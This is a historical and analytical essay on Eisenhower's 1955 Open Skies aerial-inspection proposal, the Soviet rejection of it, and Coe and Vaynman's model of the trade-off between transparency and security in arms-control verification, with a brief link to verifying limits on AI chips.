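# Eisenhower's Open Skies Proposal and Unequal Openness in Verification, from the Cold War to AI Chips

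## What Eisenhower proposed in 1955

Open Skies was a plan for mutual aerial inspection that President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet Union on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva that Britain and France also attended. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the other a full account of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Both would have the same rights, but the Soviet Union started with an advantage because it could already learn a good deal about American forces and industry from public sources, while it kept the equivalent facts about itself secret. This condition, in which one rival already knows far more of the relevant facts about the other than the other knows in return, is called asymmetric openness. Eisenhower's proposal raises the question of what happens when two states in that condition grant each other equal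 access.

The question would arise again if the United States and China agreed to limit AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models. Such an agreement would depend on chip inventory accounting, which means working out how many AI chips a state holds by adding production and imports and subtracting exports and retirements. Records of American-aligned production are more complete than records of Chinese production.

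Verification means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping an agreement. The evidence can come from unilateral monitoring, in which a state observes its rival without the rival's cooperation, for example with spies or satellites. It can also come from cooperative monitoring, which the observed state permits or assists, such as inspections, overflights and declarations. Open Skies was cooperative monitoring, but the two countries had not yet agreed on any arms limits for the photographs to check.

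Eisenhower's plan grew out of the fear of surprise attack. In his opening speech at Geneva on 18 July, quoted in Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990), he said that such an attack had a capacity for destruction "far beyond anything which man has yet known". Nuclear weapons in 1955 traveled mainly by bomber, and bombers on an airfield are easy targets, so a side that struck without warning might hope to destroy the other's bombers before they took off and thus escape retaliation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the argument Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made a week after the proposal. He said that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that a retaliatory blow would not destroy it, so a plan that made surprise impossible could prevent the war. Eisenhower understood that the Soviets also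 feared a surprise attack. In May, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he had remarked that anyone on the Soviet General Staff would be pretty worried about America's B-36 bombers.

Washington had no reliable way to see a Soviet attack coming. Its U-2 spy plane would not cross Soviet territory until 1956. John Eisenhower, the president's son, went with him to Geneva. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John Eisenhower, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he recalled that the plan would have given the United States the type of information that the Soviets could get about America "from the phone book".

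In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) admitted that his government had found no inspection method that could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to an official chronology in the Eisenhower Library, Soviet diplomats had likewise acknowledged on 10 May that a state could evade international control and manufacture bombs in secret. Because bombs are small and much easier to hide than airfields, bomber fleets and massed troops, an inspection system aimed at surprise attack had a better chance of working than one aimed at the bombs themselves.

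### From Quantico to Geneva

The idea reached Eisenhower in two ways. One was through Harold Stassen, whom he had appointed in March 1955 to review disarmament policy. On 26 May, Stassen presented the National Security Council with a plan under which each country would report its flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. If inspectors then found an unreported movement, they would have "a very good indication of hostile intentions". He also recommended that Washington stop proposing the abolition of nuclear weapons, consider focusing on the means of delivering them, and begin with an arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union alone. According to the Eisenhower Library chronology, his report also stressed the role of aircraft and photography.

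The other route began at the marine base at Quantico, Virginia, where Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, assembled a panel of experts to generate ideas for the summit. According to Boulden, the panel knew that the United States led the Soviet Union in most kinds of military capability but might lose that lead over the next five years. Its members wanted a proposal that would show whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could begin a major spending program to keep its lead. Willingness to accept intrusive inspection was a good test because an arms agreement was worth little without a way to find out about Soviet military activity. Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested mutual aerial inspection, which he had heard discussed at an arms control session in Cambridge.

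The panel's report of 10 June recommended two agreements. Under the first, the two sides would inspect each other's military installations and weapons, with no limit on arms until experience had shown whether inspection was feasible. The second would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes, with international inspectors examining and registering the planes at control points. Eisenhower's offer also put inspection before arms limits, but it confined the flights to the United States and the Soviet Union.

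Some officials thought the whole report naive. Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955) listed ten objections in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, a staff memorandum of 23 June, including that Soviet leaders did not act from fear of American strength and that no control system could depend on trusting Communists. He did not mention aerial inspection, but his objection about trust strengthens the case for it, because a government that distrusts its rival has more need of photographs.

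Rockefeller took the idea to Eisenhower in person in July. The president was interested, but Dulles hesitated. Boulden reports that Dulles was unsure of the proposal itself and worried that the United States might make an offer to suit the moment and regret it later. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, writes that Rockefeller brought him a booklet for the president on 12 July, titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", and that many of its proposals clashed with State Department policy. Dulles replied that he did not care to be Secretary of State to a president who took foreign-policy advice from outside the department. He did not object to aerial inspection as such in that reply, so at least part of his resistance was to Rockefeller advising the president on foreign policy.

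By 20 July Rockefeller had won over Robert Anderson, the second-ranking civilian at the Pentagon, and Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That evening they joined Eisenhower, Dulles and Stassen at the president's villa in Geneva. Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official who was there, later wrote that nobody argued against the proposal. His account appears in *July 20, 1955* (1955), a set of State Department records from the conference. The serious debate was over whether to place the offer inside a general statement on disarmament or let it stand alone. According to Boulden, Dulles had come to support the idea because it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk to the United States.

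The Americans wanted the offer to look unrehearsed. On 20 July, Dulles drafted a top-secret message, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (Dulles, 1955), explaining that the British and French would hear of the offer only just before the session, if at all. Officials in Washington could tell two or three trusted congressional leaders, but nobody was to hint that the move was prearranged. The State Department discussed the offer with seven leaders from the two parties and cabled back that it expected no difficulties.

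The next afternoon Eisenhower told the delegates he had been "searching my heart and mind" for something that would convince them of American sincerity. His son thought Eisenhower sincerely believed he had come up with the idea in Geneva. He may have believed this, but he had already heard Stassen's case for it in May and Rockefeller's in July.

### The blueprints, the observers and the flights

The offer took up two short paragraphs of the speech. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", from one end of each country to the other. Each would then provide the other with facilities for aerial reconnaissance, where it could take as many pictures as it chose and bring them home to study. Eisenhower called this "but a beginning". The offer included no arms cuts, which would follow only once the two sides had a proven inspection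 system, and only to the extent that the system gave assured results.

American delegates supplied the details at the end of August, in an outline for the United Nations subcommittee on disarmament that Boulden quotes from the official records. It began with the blueprints, in which each government would state the "identification, strength, command structure and disposition" of the personnel, units and equipment in all its major land, sea and air forces, including organized reserves and paramilitary forces. Each government would also provide a complete list of its military plants, facilities and installations, with their locations. The plan excluded the designs of nuclear weapons. Stassen had asked for clarity on that point at the National Security Council on 28 July, and Eisenhower answered that of course the plan did not involve them.

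The two governments would exchange their lists in stages, on a schedule that assured "simultaneous delivery of similar types of information". Otherwise, one government could take the other's lists, find a pretext and withdraw before handing over its own. With matched stages, a government that withdrew would have received only the types of information it had also provided.

Each delivery would be subject to immediate spot checks. Observers stationed with land, sea and air forces, and at other key points, would compare the lists with what they found. The Soviet proposal of 10 May had already called for control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields, from which inspectors could watch for dangerous concentrations of troops. The Americans included these posts in their outline, so the August plan combined both sides' ideas, at least on paper.

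Aircraft would supplement the observers on the ground. Each country would use its own planes and equipment and could fly as often as it liked, but a representative of the host country would be aboard every flight. The host would designate sites to support the missions. The outline left entry and exit points, crew clearance and air traffic control to further negotiation.

Photographic flights over the whole country could have revealed an airfield missing from the other side's list. Ground observers alone could have visited the listed installations and counted what was there, but they would have had no reason to visit a place that the list omitted. Each side would have used the blueprints to learn what to expect, the observers to check the entries, and the photographs to check whether the list was complete.

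The prospect of unlimited flights alarmed some Americans too. Senator William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance over the United States all dropping nuclear bombs at once. According to the State Department record of 28 July, Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few planes.

### American motives

Four interpretations of the offer have circulated since 1955: a first step toward disarmament, a test of Soviet seriousness, a propaganda move, and a way to gather intelligence. Documents support each interpretation, and some documents support two.

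Private remarks, as well as the public speech, suggest that the proposal was meant as a sincere first step. In the closed meeting of 28 July, Eisenhower said the purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the plan a practical beginning of inspection. Dulles granted that the proposal was dramatic but described it as a serious means of starting a disarmament program. He urged his colleagues not to follow it up "as if it were a propaganda stunt", and proposed sending Moscow a note with more details. He also advised against criticizing the Soviets for failing to accept, at least for a month.

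The desire to test Moscow came from the Quantico panel. It is compatible with sincerity, since a government that wants inspection will also want to know whether its rival could ever tolerate it. But the panel had also concluded that a Soviet refusal would let the United States rearm with a clear conscience, which made the offer attractive whatever Moscow answered.

The best evidence on propaganda comes from Dulles himself, a week before he warned against the stunt. His telegram of 20 July predicted that the offer's "spectacular appearance" might deprive the Soviet Union of the advantage it drew from the slogan "ban the bomb". The slogan was embarrassing because the American delegation opposed any reference to a ban in the conference's final directive, and the British and French felt unable to join that opposition. Dulles told the Council afterward that the delegation had kept the ban out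 without public notice. The offer to open American territory to Soviet cameras gave the public something other than a ban to discuss.

Several newspapers saw it this way at the time. In Time's *IKE’S PROPOSAL*, a collection of press reactions, James Reston of the *New York Times* wrote that the president had "joined the propaganda parade with a vengeance", and the *Chicago Tribune* judged that he had put the plan forward "not to be accepted but to be rejected". The London *News Chronicle* also gave the plan almost no chance of acceptance, but its writer thought Eisenhower was saying what he deeply felt.

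Publicity could also help win agreement. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an October 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said the United States aimed to bring "maximum moral pressure on the Russians". It cited as a precedent Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international atomic pool, which the Soviets first attacked but came around to after nearly three years, as the idea gained support elsewhere. On this view, propaganda was a way to negotiate, and it made sense only if the Soviets might eventually agree.

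The evidence for an intelligence motive is one sentence in the same telegram. Dulles wrote that military advisers agreed that "we would gain more information than would Soviets", and that Radford was enthusiastic. In *Appendix Seven (Chapter Nine, Note 122)*, on UCLA's site, the historian Marc Trachtenberg calls the proposal "admittedly very one-sided". He argues that the administration had very little interest in arms control arrangements that the Soviets might accept, since Moscow would insist on parity and Washington was ahead.

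The telegram is hard to dismiss, because Dulles wrote it in secret, before anyone had heard the Soviet answer. But it does not show that the plan was merely a spying scheme, which is what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it on the evening of 21 July, after the speech. Photographs of Soviet airfields could warn of an attack only because they were intelligence. An American official could want them for both reassurance and advantage, and the surviving papers suggest that most of the officials involved did. Trachtenberg's stronger claim, that the administration was not interested in acceptable terms, fits Dulles better than Eisenhower.

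The papers of July 1955 do not support the popular story that Eisenhower expected a refusal from the start. The *Chicago Tribune* was already telling a version of that story in the reactions that Time collected. Dulles's telegram contains no forecast of the Soviet reply, and its comparison of what each side would learn matters only if Moscow might accept. On 28 July Eisenhower told the Council that some of the Soviet delegates had apparently taken the suggestion as a serious proposal, and he wanted to keep pushing it, even if that meant accepting some Soviet inspection proposals. His son remembered him as "quite prepared to go through with it" and greatly disappointed when it failed, though a son's recollection after thirty years is weaker evidence than the minutes.

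Eisenhower may well have thought the Soviets were unlikely to accept his proposal. He knew how Moscow had treated earlier inspection schemes, and in his memoirs he wrote of an "intransigent Soviet refusal" that seemed for a time as if it might give way. But that does not mean he intended the proposal to fail. When Khrushchev pressed him over drinks after the session to take the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead, Eisenhower said he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his. Eisenhower told the Council that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out".

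## Why equal access gives unequal information

In a hypothetical example, two rival states, one open and one closed, each have 100 facts that matter to the other, such as where the airfields are and how many bombers stand on them. The closed state already knows 90 of the open state's facts, while the open state knows only 20 of the closed state's. They agree to let each other's aircraft fly anywhere, and the flights raise each side's knowledge of the other to 95 facts. The open state learns 75 facts and the closed state learns 5. The open state gains 70 more because it knew 70 fewer before the flights.

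The difference would be 70 whenever both sides finished at the same level. If both ended at 92, the open state would gain 72 facts and the closed state 2. Less thorough flights would narrow the difference without reversing it. If they uncovered half of what each side still did not know, the open state would learn 40 facts and the closed state 5.

The United States and the Soviet Union started from very unequal positions. Writing in 1957 in *Studies in Intelligence*, a classified CIA journal, Joseph Becker compared what each country could get from the other's publications. Soviet buyers could obtain almost anything on sale to the American public. *Aviation Week* ran material on SAGE, the American radar-warning system, on 30 January 1956, and by 9 February a Soviet technical bulletin had an illustrated article based on it. Soviet law, meanwhile, classified roughly half of the scientific and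 technical papers that dealt with military defense or new industrial processes. Becker was especially frustrated that the United States spent heavily to find fragments of geodetic data, the measurements that fix exact positions on the earth's surface, while Soviet planners could easily get large-scale American maps from which to locate missile targets.

Counting facts treats them as equally valuable, but a bomber's weak point is worth more than the number of bunks in a barracks. CIA analysts faced this problem in 1951, when they studied a proposed inventory of all American and Soviet forces, with inspectors to check it. In *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, they wrote that Moscow already had "far more information on the US than vice-versa", so they thought the early phases could be arranged for Washington to learn more of value than Moscow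 did. They expected this advantage to be harder to keep later, and they particularly wanted to protect research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, where the United States was ahead. They recommended leaving out the sensitive parts of those subjects and generally limiting inspectors to counting and measuring.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on another part of the estimate, which deals with "collateral" information, the CIA's term for facts that inspectors learn beyond what they need to check compliance. The CIA's examples included economic conditions, standards of training and the upkeep of equipment. The analysts expected the United States to gain relatively more of this information because the Soviet system was closed. But they thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which its own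 spies had learned little. The United States therefore stood to gain most from inspections that located and counted things, while the Soviet Union stood to gain most from a close look at how things worked. Eisenhower's plan offered photographs and force lists but not the designs of nuclear weapons, so it was close to the kind of inspection the CIA had thought favorable to the United States.

A single photograph can provide both the evidence needed to verify an agreement and collateral information. In the same issue of the CIA journal, Charles Mathews wrote that aerial photography of Soviet airfields would yield their coordinates, radar landmarks for bombing, and details of runways and fuel storage. The same information could help an analyst judge whether the Soviets could launch an attack from an airfield and help a bomber crew destroy it. Mathews calculated that if a picture showed a target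 between two surveyed points 100 miles apart, analysts could fix its position to within 50 feet. At the time, American intelligence did not know the exact locations of many Soviet airfields along the Arctic coast.

### When disclosure helps the discloser

A state can also gain by revealing facts about itself. If a rival overestimates its forces and is arming to match them, the truth may persuade the rival to slow down. Sometimes an announcement is enough. In January 1960 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet armed forces had 3,623,000 personnel. American analysts checked the figure against the evidence they already had and concluded in an intelligence estimate, *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, that it was substantially correct.

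Coe and Vaynman use a similar argument to justify assuming that inspection never improves the inspected state's position in a conflict. They reason that if a state would benefit from its rival knowing a fact, it would reveal that fact with or without an arms agreement. This is persuasive for facts like troop numbers, which the rival can check against what it already knows, but less so for claims that something does not exist. A state with only a few bombers cannot prove that it has no others by announcing it. It would have to let its rival look at every airfield, and the rival would then know that the state was less dangerous than it had seemed and also easier to attack. Khrushchev had reason to fear exposing this kind of weakness.

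The effect of disclosure depends on what the rival already believed and how it can use the information. News that an opponent is weak may calm a government that was arming out of fear, but encourage one that was considering an attack. Similarly, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of states racing to build a dangerous military technology, in which revealing the rivals' capabilities had two opposing effects on the risk of disaster.

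Secrets also lose value as rivals discover them by other means. Finkelstein (1962) argued in *Arms Inspection* that the risk of admitting inspectors to strategic facilities depended heavily on what the two sides already knew about each other's forces. He also thought that Soviet strategic strength relied far more on secrecy than Western strength did. The United States would have lost very little from a Soviet flight over an airfield already on a published map, but the Soviet Union would have lost a good deal from an American flight over an airfield that the United States had never located.

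### Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model

Two rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing at the start on the settlement that the race would eventually produce. Coe and Vaynman argue that the transparency-security trade-off prevents this. The trade-off is the conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that the rival can exploit it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but this doesn't explain why a state refuses to give inspectors enough access to prove that it is not arming.

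Coe and Vaynman's model has two players, a monitoring state and an arming state, which bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in each period. The monitoring state begins a period by offering a division of the issues or by taking a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. The model treats all these actions as conflict, which ends the game. After an offer, the arming state chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If it accepts, it then secretly decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states learn of it at once. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so when the arming state is open.

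Without a deal, the arming state invests in arms and stays closed. It stays closed because the monitoring state could use what it learned in a conflict. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, the arming state is not trying to hide its intentions, since both sides know that it will arm.

In a deal, the arming state agrees not to invest, and the monitoring state offers it a better settlement in return. The conditions for such a deal use these quantities, in simpler notation than Coe and Vaynman's:

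| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight a state puts on a payoff one period later, between 0 and 1. Issues worth 1 in every period are worth 1/(1 − δ) in total |
| k | The cost of investing in arms for one period |
| λ | The chance that one period's investment succeeds |
| τ | The chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not succeeded |
| N | The arming state's value from conflict once it has the new arms |
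| C | The arming state's value if there is no deal and it stays closed |
| P | The arming state's value if the monitoring state catches and punishes it |
| S | The surplus from a deal: 1/(1 − δ) minus what the two states together would get under punishment |
| M(τ) | The monitoring state's value from conflict when the other state is open enough to make the chance of detection τ |

The transparency requirement ensures that secret cheating does not pay:

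**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k**

The right side is the arming state's expected gain from investing for one period, which is the chance of success times the advantage of being newly armed over being punished, minus the cost. The left side is the largest expected loss a cheater can face under the deal, which is the surplus times the chance that the cheating is discovered. Cheating is discovered if the investment succeeds, with probability λ, or if it fails and the monitoring state detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ). A higher τ increases the expected loss, so the requirement sets a minimum for τ. The arming state can stay closed if spies and other unilateral monitoring reach that minimum, but otherwise it has to open up.

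The security requirement ensures that neither state does better by openly breaking the deal:

**1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

The right side is everything the two states have to divide. On the left, δM(τ) is what the monitoring state could get by exploiting the arming state's openness in a conflict next period. The terms after it are what the arming state could get by shutting out the monitors and spending k on arms, which would bring it N if the investment succeeded and C if it failed. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided by the time the arming state can break the deal. If the left side exceeds the right, no division can satisfy both states. Since M(τ) rises as the arming state reveals more, the requirement sets a maximum for τ.

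A deal that depends on openness is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum that is safe for the arming state. When the minimum is higher, any level that would deter cheating gives the monitoring state too much to exploit. A compromise between the two levels is worse, because it neither deters cheating nor keeps the arming state safe.

As an example with invented numbers, let δ be 0.9, so that the issues are worth 10 in total, and let λ be 0.1. Suppose that the surplus is 0.25, the gain from cheating is 0.144, and the punishment for cheating is a return to the situation without a deal, so that P equals C. The transparency requirement is then 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.25 ≥ 0.144, so τ must be at least 0.6. The chance of detection without cooperation is only 0.1, so the arming state has to open up. If C is 4.94, the security requirement is that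 the monitoring state's value from conflict be at most 10 − 4.94 − 0.16 = 4.9, where 0.16 is the gain from cheating divided by δ.

The monitoring state's value from conflict starts at 4. Whether a deal exists depends on how quickly that value rises as detection improves:

| Chance of detection | Value from conflict, rising by 1 per unit of added detection | Value from conflict, rising by 3 per unit of added detection |
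|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

If the value rises by 1 per unit, it reaches the limit of 4.9 only when detection is certain, so the maximum is 1.0 and any level of openness from 0.6 upward supports a deal. If it rises by 3 per unit, it reaches 4.9 when detection is 0.4, which is below the minimum of 0.6, so there is no deal. The dividing line is a rise of 1.8 per unit. For simplicity, the example holds the minimum fixed at 0.6. In the full model it can move, because a monitoring state that gains more from conflict may punish cheating differently.

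Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness had no effect on conflict, some level of monitoring would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat. Better technology does not necessarily reduce that effect. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that technologies that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. In the example, a sharper camera raises the chance of detection, but it may also raise the monitoring state's value from conflict.

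Reciprocal inspections do not remove the obstacle either. In the version of the model in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, both states can arm and monitor each other, and they still reach no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either of them. A closed state that would be unsafe under inspection gets little compensation from the right to inspect a rival it already knows well.

Open Skies fits the model imperfectly because it included no arms limits. In the model, a state opens up only as part of a deal that restrains arming, because otherwise it gives away information and gets nothing in return. Any Soviet benefit from the flights themselves had to come mainly from something the model leaves out, such as reassurance that the United States was not preparing a surprise attack.

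### Why openness costs some states more

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states considering the same kind of inspection. In one, a free press reports on military and economic affairs, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military runs the sites and helps keep the regime in power. Inspectors in the first state would see little that was both secret and useful. In the second, they might learn about other weapons, the condition of the economy, corruption, or dissent among officers. The same gain in detection would therefore raise the monitoring state's value from conflict more in the closed state than in the open one.

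Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme case. According to Coe and Vaynman, the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how Saddam was protected, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed inspections of sites connected to this office even after it had suspended its weapons programs, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. A closed state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is cheating.

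Open societies can have dangerous secrets too, as Britain did between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscription could expand an army quickly and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, warned that inspection might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and a year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty had said in its warning that the low stocks were acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them.

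The British worried partly about how France, a friend, would react. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack under the Locarno Treaty, and France would have reason to doubt that guarantee if inspectors revealed the empty stocks. Although Britain had a parliamentary government and a free press, it faced a severe trade-off because it had one particular weakness to hide.

However, British officials were divided over inspection. In mid-September 1933 a newspaper report, *Powers' Arms*, said Britain was understood to have accepted French proposals for inspecting armaments. Less than a week later New Zealand's Northern Advocate reported that the heads of the army and navy strongly opposed inspection of arsenals and dockyards. These were press accounts of private discussions, so they are weaker evidence than the Cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman cite. But they suggest that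 some ministers would accept a risk that their military advisers would not. The disarmament conference of the time also had a larger political problem, because Germany demanded equal rights in armaments and France wanted more security guarantees before it would disarm. Fear of inspection made an agreement harder to reach, but the conference might have failed even without that fear.

### Assumptions and rival explanations

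Two of Coe and Vaynman's assumptions make monitoring look easier than it often is. One is that everyone learns at once when a state has successfully armed. They reason that a state with new weapons wants its rival to know, so that it can demand better terms. That is plausible for a state that wants concessions. But Eisenhower's plan was supposed to prevent surprise attack, and a state planning one would hide its weapons until it used them. If successful arming can stay secret, the monitoring state needs a higher chance of detection to deter it.

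Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring produces no false alarms, though they accept that frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain. Finkelstein describes how serious this problem was in negotiations over a nuclear test ban, because an earthquake can look like an underground explosion on a seismograph. The Western powers wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Such visits could clear a state of false suspicion, but they would also let the inspectors see other things.

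Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. In the United States, for example, hawks often rejected monitoring arrangements that doves thought were good enough. Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels result from the trade-off. If inspection carried no security risk, both governments could accept whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious hawk demanded, which would end the quarrel. This explains quarrels about verification well, but it does less to explain why a government would refuse inspection because secrecy helps it rule, as Finkelstein thought the Communist states did. Coe and Vaynman can count a threat to the regime as a security risk, as they do for Iraq, but the more kinds of risk they include, the harder it is to find a refusal that would contradict their theory.

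Perhaps the two sides want different things. David Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) criticizes Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals. (He is not the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who called Eisenhower's proposal one-sided.) Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that adversaries must be willing to strike a deal before verification matters, and that each wants the best possible terms for itself. Coe and Vaynman answer that good enough monitoring would catch a hostile state's cheating immediately, so neither side would have to trust the other. Hostility alone may not rule out agreement, since an analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. But monitoring cannot help if there are no terms that both sides prefer to an arms race.

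A government may also reject a deal because it is winning the race. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as separate aims of arms control, and argues that successful agreements have served several at once. Coe and Vaynman respond that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it through a deal, as cheaply as possible. Such a deal would require the weaker side to accept its inferiority in writing, which it may refuse to do if it hopes to catch up.

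Limits themselves can also do too much economic harm. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. The interwar powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. Violations would have been easier to detect without inspectors, but the ban would have deprived every economy of trucks and tractors. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of harm.

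It is hard to tell from the Cold War negotiations which explanation mattered most, because governments had reasons to misrepresent what they were arguing about. Finkelstein cites the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who thought the disputes of 1952 and of 1954 to 1957 were about the arms cuts themselves and not about inspection, and the American scholar Bernhard Bechhoefer, who suggested that the Soviet Union used the disagreement over cuts to avoid facing the problem of inspection. Finkelstein thought governments might argue about inspection because serious talks on cuts would reveal their strategic concerns. American proposals are not always reliable evidence either. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Records of internal Soviet discussions are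 scarcer, so Coe and Vaynman's account of early Soviet thinking relies largely on public statements and on what American analysts believed.

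## Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet leaders rejected Open Skies in private on the evening they heard it, but did not attack it as firmly in public until the end of the year. They gave several reasons over those five months, some so late that they probably did not cause the refusal. Historians now favor one reason that no Soviet leader could have admitted.

### From polite interest to open attack

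Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session of 21 July and, before Eisenhower spoke, restated Moscow's disarmament plan of 10 May. The plan accepted the West's proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and would have banned atomic weapons in stages. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Bulganin said after the speeches that such frank statements would no doubt help the search for solutions. He suggested that the foreign ministers draft a recommendation to the United Nations.

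Eisenhower's memoirs, which Boulden quotes, describe a warmer response, with Bulganin finding "real merit" in the proposal and promising to study it at once. Bulganin may have said this, since the telegram is only a summary and could have left it out. But a week after the session, Eisenhower told the National Security Council only that Bulganin had indicated the Soviet Union would study the plan.

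At the buffet that followed, Eisenhower explained his idea to Khrushchev, who led the Communist Party and dominated the delegation, and to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was with them, and Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the exchange would not help disarmament or security and would merely let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He added that it would leave armaments as they were and might even allow them to grow.

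Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, joined the group and said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower replied that during the war Zhukov would surely have given many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev said that was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides that neither was preparing a surprise attack, but Khrushchev held to his position.

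Bohlen wrote that Khrushchev thought the president was sincere. In Eisenhower's account, in the State Department record of 28 July, Khrushchev called the plan primarily a propaganda move. The day after the buffet, Khrushchev told a group that people at conferences always made proposals they knew others would turn down. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not been talking about the president.

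On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries had vast territories in which "one can conceal anything". He also objected that the plan left out forces and installations in other countries.

Bulganin developed this second objection in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September. According to Boulden, he accepted in principle an exchange of information about armed forces, but wanted all states to submit it to an international control organization. He also wanted any aerial photography to cover the forces and bases on the territory of other states. Eisenhower was recovering from a heart attack and could not yet answer in detail, but he wrote that he was "encouraged" that Bulganin was giving the proposal such full consideration (*Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, 1955).

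Molotov said at a foreign ministers' meeting on 10 November that his government would consider aerial photography favorably as one form of control, but only in the "final stage" of reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. The 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine called this an acceptance with a condition so severe that it amounted to a rejection. Both governments had admitted that they knew of no way to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, so the final stage was unlikely ever to arrive.

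Khrushchev was blunter in a speech to the Supreme Soviet on 29 December, published in Bulganin and Khrushchev's *Report to the Supreme Soviet on the Trip to India, Burma and Afghanistan* (1956). He said that flights without arms cuts would only inflame fears of war, and that a state could use the photographs to choose the most convenient moment for a sudden attack. He considered the plan no different in substance from military reconnaissance.

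Eisenhower thought the gap between Bulganin's reply and Khrushchev's showed that the Soviet delegates disagreed, but there is little sign of this in what the others said. In a telegram written that day, Dulles reported that Khrushchev, Zhukov and Molotov had all reacted very negatively. Khrushchev later gave a different explanation, telling Harold Stassen in London on 24 April 1956 that Soviet leaders had held back from a flat rejection only out of regard for Eisenhower, according to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1956). The writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine thought Soviet leaders had feared world opinion until they saw that the plan was not winning support, even among America's allies. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that Moscow had decided against the plan well before it said so in public.

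### Spying and bombing targets

Khrushchev objected at the buffet that the flights would serve intelligence and that the plan contained no arms cuts. He was still making both objections in December. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that Soviet leaders had also argued, in private talks with the Americans, that the territories were too vast for aerial photography to reveal much, but Bohlen did not record this. The argument is weak in any case, because if cameras could find so little, Moscow had little to fear from them and no reason to ask for flights over more countries.

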